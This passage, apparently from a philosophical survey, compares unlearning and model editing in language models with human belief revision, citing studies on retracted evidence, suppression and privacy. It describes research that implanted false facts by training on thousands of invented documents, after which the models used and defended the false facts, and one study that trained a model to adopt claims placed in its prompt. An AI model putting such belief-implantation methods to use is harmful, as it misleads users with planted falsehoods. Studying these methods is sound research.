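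Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the practical test as an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science studies. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. If a model acts as though it has a degree of belief about a patient, a single probability should predict all 16 outputs. For example, a model that seems 70 per cent sure that a patient has the disease should order a test if told to do so when the probability of disease is above 50 per cent, but not if told to do so only when it is above 90 per cent.

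For the most capable models, predictions based on one number per case put pairs of outputs in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The questions were all yes-or-no questions about information in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that models hold what they learned in training in the same way.

Even if a model's answers express beliefs, it may be unclear whose they are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe a view on which a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text and has no beliefs of its own. Removing a belief might then change what only one simulated character says. On another view, a model is more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it, consistent or not. Developers also train models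 to give truthful answers, which counts against both views, but Hase and colleagues think nobody knows how far that training goes towards giving a model beliefs.

Much of the comparison doesn't depend on whether models have mental states. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, say that a system "knows" something if it has encoded it in a way that lets it reproduce the content or act on it, whether or not it has mental states. That definition is enough to ask whether the content is still there. It isn't enough to call the model unreasonable for keeping the content, because a database can also meet the definition and nobody calls a database unreasonable for storing claims without evidence.

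### Weights without their training data

A trained model is much like Sally, who believes that broccoli is healthy and no longer knows why. It can state what it learned, but its weights contain no list of the documents it learned from. Neither Sally nor the model keeps the record of justifications that a reason maintenance system would.

Karen is better placed than either, because she remembers the report and can tell which of her beliefs the mix-up affects. A model's developer has to work this out for it, and sometimes no single document states the false belief. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming, and concludes that swallows are fish. That claim appears nowhere in its training data, just as the claim that Karen's history course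 was easy appeared nowhere in her report.

Niwa and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind models' wrong answers by having the models state the fact that led them to each one. They then used gradient ascent to make that statement less likely, while making the facts behind the right answer more likely. Accuracy on new questions rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. They also tried tracing mistakes to particular training examples and suppressing those. For one model and one set of questions, this left accuracy on new questions unchanged at 42.9 per cent. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced the answer, but here the explanations seem to have been a better guide to what to suppress than the training data was.

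A developer who retrains a model without the data can see what it might have been. With people, researchers can at best compare groups, as in the experiment with coloured balls. That gives them an average for a simple task, but they can't learn from it what one particular student would now think of her history course if she had never seen the evidence.

But Karen remembers the mix-up, so the same report wouldn't fool her twice. A model retrained without a false document has learned nothing about that document, so it may learn the same falsehood again if a copy turns up in later training data.

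Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, apply the counterfactual standard to each answer a model gives. They point out that most methods instead aim for a refusal, an even spread over all possible answers, or a very low probability for the unwanted one. These targets are correct only if the retained data happen to support them. Suppose the retained data alone would make it 70 per cent likely that an invented author writes in English, because most authors in the data do. If a developer forces the combined probability of all answers meaning "English" down to 10 per cent, the model is wrong by at least 60 percentage points. If she suppresses only one wording, the model may still give the same answer in other words. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma.

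They propose subtracting only what the deleted data contributed to each answer:

log p_R(answer) = log p_D(answer) − Δ(answer)

Here p_D is the probability that the original model gives an answer, p_R is the probability that it would have given that answer after learning from the retained data alone, and Δ is the contribution of the deleted data. Nobody can calculate Δ exactly without retraining. Karen has the same difficulty when she tries to subtract the report's contribution from her odds of 8:1. Cong and colleagues estimate Δ with two small helper models, one trained on the unwanted material and similar material worth keeping, the other only on the similar material. They subtract the first helper's output from the original model's and add the second's. On a benchmark of facts about invented authors, this method got the best overall score in five of six settings. But it doesn't change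 the original weights, so it corrects the answers without removing the content.

Deleting data also gives nobody a reason to think that what the model learned is false. Someone might withdraw her photographs from a company, for example, even though they were correctly identified as hers. Harman would let a person keep a belief if she lost the evidence for it without learning that it was false. The reason for changing the weights must therefore be something other than the deletion, such as an error in the data or the rights of the person the data describe.

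### Telling a model to disregard something

A model told to disregard something is more like a juror than like Karen, because someone else has decided what it should disregard. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how ten language models respond when a user withdraws a piece of evidence during a conversation. Anyone can download these models, which have about 4 to 32 billion weights each.

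In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one case, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority, so the correct answer was B. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. The correct answer was still B, because B had the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate had the highest score, so the answer should have changed.

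The models got nearly every first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when it should stay the same. A model that avoided whoever had just lost priority would produce this pattern. In some of their written reasoning, the models did leave that candidate out and compare only the other two. They were treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one, since losing priority removes one reason for choosing B but doesn't give a reason against B.

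Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a task about keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI) and on two sets of logic problems (FOLIO and ProofWriter). They also let the models write a brief reason before answering. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
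|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the logic problems, the models again did worse when they should have kept their answer, but on bAbI they did slightly worse when they should have changed it. They also got many of the first questions in these three tasks wrong, so some of the later errors probably have little to do with the withdrawal.

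Explicit instructions helped little. Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, to check their previous answer, or to judge afresh without assuming that the answer should change. The instruction to review the remaining evidence worked best, raising accuracy on answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the candidates task and fell by 0.8 on FOLIO. A general request to be accurate raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

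Further training on examples of the same task did far more. It raised accuracy on answers that should stay by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. One model went from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent on the candidates. However, models trained only on the candidates improved by 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, and one of them got worse at FOLIO. They may have learned to answer this kind of question rather than to reconsider evidence in general.

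People tend to make the opposite mistake. After a retraction, participants in the coloured-ball experiment dropped too little, whereas these models often dropped too much. The experiments measured different things, since the people gave probabilities and the models had to pick an answer, and nobody gave both groups the same task. But neither group reliably worked out what the remaining evidence supported, and telling them to do so made little difference in either experiment.

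The models' mistake may also depend on whether the content came from the conversation or from training. Park and colleagues withdrew evidence that had appeared only in the conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false claims into a model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. On the whole, this lowered its belief in the claims only slightly. The same warning lowered belief substantially when a claim was in the prompt instead. Models may therefore give up what they have just read too easily and hardly give up what they learned in training. In holding on to what they learned, they resemble the students in the firefighter experiments.

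Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to close this gap by training a model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves as if it does. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false claims in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. But when a user challenged its answers, it gave up these claims more readily than a model that had learned them in training.

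A developer can erase a statement from a conversation by starting a new one without it, as long as no copy was saved to memory. This easily meets the counterfactual standard, because the model has the same weights and has not read the statement in the new conversation. To get the same result, a judge would have to dismiss the jury and hold a new trial.

### Changing the weights

Changing a model's weights acts directly on what produces its answers, as a drug acts on a brain. But some ways of doing this are much more like persuasion than others. Slocum and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to assert a false claim. One was a direct edit, which alters selected weights so that the model completes a sentence differently, for example with a new baking temperature. The other was further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the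 same number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents took the false claim for granted and gave background and reasons for it.

The researchers judged how deeply a model held a claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represented true statements. For example, a model that believed in the higher temperature should use it when writing software for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The edited models did badly throughout, often applying one consequence of the claim but missing the rest. The models trained on documents usually passed. They maintained the claim through long debates with another model and sometimes tried to persuade it. Letting them reason for longer made almost no difference.

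Claims that contradicted basic science were less firmly established. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Karen could be inconsistent about her talent in the same way.

The direct edit resembles the pill that deletes one of Karen's beliefs. The documents surround a claim with other content that supports it, as the firefighter students' explanations did. Slocum and colleagues planted claims rather than removing them. But if a model holds a claim deeply because much else it has learned fits with it, training the model against a single sentence is unlikely to remove the claim.

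An intervention can also give a model the right answer with the wrong degree of confidence. Suppose two people both estimate that a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, one from 4 tosses and the other from 64. They then watch 16 more tosses, of which 4 are heads. The first should lower her estimate to 35 per cent (7/20), but the second only to 65 per cent (52/80), because the second person's original estimate was based on more tosses.

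*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measured this weight in nine language models by showing them the same sixteen new observations after different kinds of earlier evidence. In one test, the researchers replaced the earlier record with steering, which means adding numbers to a model's internal calculations. The steered models made the predictions that a long record would have led to. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the sixteen observations then removed the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In a model with a different design, the effect persisted. Checking only the current answer would have missed the difference, but the counterfactual standard, which extends to responses to new information, covers it.

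### Unlearning as rational belief revision

If models have beliefs, developers might be able to use the rules for what Karen should think after the mix-up to decide what a model should do after unlearning. In the talk *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase proposed treating unlearning as a special case of rational belief revision, in which a believer gives up an old belief. The aim would be to lower the model's confidence in a claim to the appropriate level. Unlike the AGM model, Hase's version would apply to a believer with limited reasoning ability.

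Hase picked out three obstacles from a list of twelve that he and his colleagues had drawn up for model editing. One is that it is often unclear how far a change should spread. For example, a model that unlearns who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020 might also need to become less sure how many men have held the office, or who was deputy prime minister that year. Researchers usually divide their material into what the model should forget and what it should retain, which leaves no place for facts in which the model's confidence should change a little. Hase said that, as far as he knew, nobody working on unlearning tested for such effects. Cong and colleagues have since addressed part of the problem with a method that lets an answer lose only some of its support.

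How far a change to one belief should spread to others also depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues point out that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same news if they start from different background beliefs. A tester who doesn't know a model's background beliefs can't tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake.

Models also get less context than Karen did. She heard who had made the mistake and how, whereas a model usually gets a bare statement, such as that Big Ben is not in London, with no source or evidence. A sensible person would reject it. Developers want their own corrections to take effect however implausible they seem, but they also want the finished model to resist users who tell it falsehoods. Hase and colleagues complain that it is unclear which of these two behaviors tests of editing are meant to measure.

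The last obstacle is that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can answer "Yes" with a probability of 95 per cent, or it can answer "Yes, I am 95 per cent sure" every time. If the evidence now supports only 60 per cent confidence, a developer might lower the probability of "Yes" to 60 per cent, but the model could still say it was 95 per cent sure whenever it answered yes. Nobody knows which of the two reflects what a given model takes to be true, or whether it has a single degree of confidence.

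To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right answer was known. They generated sentences about people and things, with built-in connections between facts. For example, where someone studied affected what job they probably had. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on these sentences until it had memorised more than 90 per cent of 100,000 facts. They also gave the sentences to an ideal Bayesian believer, a program that calculates exactly how probable each fact is.

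They then edited single facts in the language model and compared its other answers with the ideal believer's. In one case they changed the university where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in this invented world should have changed her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician. The model gave the new university when asked, but still gave the old job. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed the answer to a connected question, the model answered the edited question correctly every time but the connected one only 1 per cent of the time.

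This is much like deleting Karen's belief about her talent while leaving her belief about the history course. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, since theirs never learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean. They also tested only one editing method, which replaced facts rather than removing them.

The same ideal believer could be used to judge removals, because it works by counting. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible answer and adds 1 for each sentence that supports it. Suppose there are ten possible universities, eight sentences say that someone went to Yale, and two say Harvard. The probability of Yale is (1 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 45 per cent. Without the eight Yale sentences, the probability of Yale falls to 1/12, about 8 per cent, and the probability of Harvard rises from 15 to 25 per cent. The ideal believer can make this calculation only because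 it has kept its counts. A believer with only her present credences would need something like Titelbaum's extended rule for lost information.

Later work suggests that models can learn to revise their opinions more rationally. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes models that recommended flights after seeing a few of a customer's choices. Models trained to copy an ideal Bayesian's recommendations came close to its behaviour, while models trained on the correct answers fell short. This result concerns how a trained model responds to evidence in its input. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that training itself updates the weights in a Bayesian way. A model could therefore handle evidence in a conversation very well and still respond to an unlearning procedure in ways that no rational believer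 would.

### When the aim is privacy or safety

Many people want unlearning for reasons other than making a model more rational. The announcement for *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), a Vector Institute workshop on unlearning, lists privacy rights, copyright, bias and harmful behaviour as its purposes. Hase himself raised the objection that unlearning may really be about preventing leaks, resisting attackers or filtering content.

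The objection is right about the choice of what to remove. A rational believer with good evidence about how to make a weapon would go on believing it, whereas a developer who removes that knowledge wants the model to be less well informed than its evidence allows. Rationality still bears on everything else in the model. Aslam and colleagues imagine a man called Dorian, who was falsely accused of fraud on an anonymous forum. A language model learned the allegations and repeats them when someone types his name. Dorian wants them gone, but he would presumably like the model to keep describing him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. If the allegations had also led the model to cast doubt on his honesty in business, that should go as well. Karen faces the same questions about what should remain.

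Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting. The strongest is never to have known something, or to forget it so exactly that one might never have known it. Their example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator trained from scratch after its makers removed explicit pictures from the data. A weaker mode is to know something and forget it imperfectly. Dorian would get this from approximate unlearning, with some risk that the allegations resurface. In the weakest mode, one still knows something but doesn't act on it. When the programming assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced other people's code, its makers added a filter to block exact copies and left the model unchanged. Aslam and colleagues say this is suppression, not really forgetting.

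They think people can reasonably object to suppression even if the filter never fails. If a state collected detailed records of where its citizens had been, a promise never to use them would not be enough, because the citizens object to the state having the records at all. On this view, a test that finds no leak does not show that a person has received what she was owed.

The philosopher Rima Basu draws similar distinctions for people in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022). No-trace forgetting erases a memory completely, which she thinks is probably impossible. In archival forgetting, a memory fades because it seems unimportant but may return, as when an actor's name comes to you while you wash the dishes. In siloing, a person keeps a memory separate from the rest of her thinking. For example, a doctor who meets a patient at the shops should not bring up his rash.

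No-trace forgetting corresponds to retraining, and siloing corresponds to a filter, but archival forgetting has no exact counterpart among the methods for models. Approximate unlearning is meant to remove content, whereas an archived memory is still there and only harder to reach. In practice, many unlearned models also seem to retain the content in a less accessible form, since a little further training brings it back.

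Basu argues that people sometimes have a moral duty to forget, even when a belief is true and well supported. Courts used to destroy the records of juvenile offenders so that a mistake at fifteen would not define someone for life. Basu also thinks people should give up what they learned by snooping, much as American courts exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating a defendant's rights. Neither example depends on the evidence being false, so her argument fits a privacy request better than Karen's case does.

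How much forgetting one can demand also depends on how much is possible. Basu thinks people have enough influence over what they dwell on to have some duty to forget. Aslam and colleagues hold that it would be too much to ask a friend to forget an embarrassing episode exactly, because nobody can. Developers can retrain a model, so they may have a duty that no friend could have. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 retrained the model without the explicit pictures but kept the work of artists who had asked them to remove it. Copies of the earlier version, trained on both, were still in circulation.
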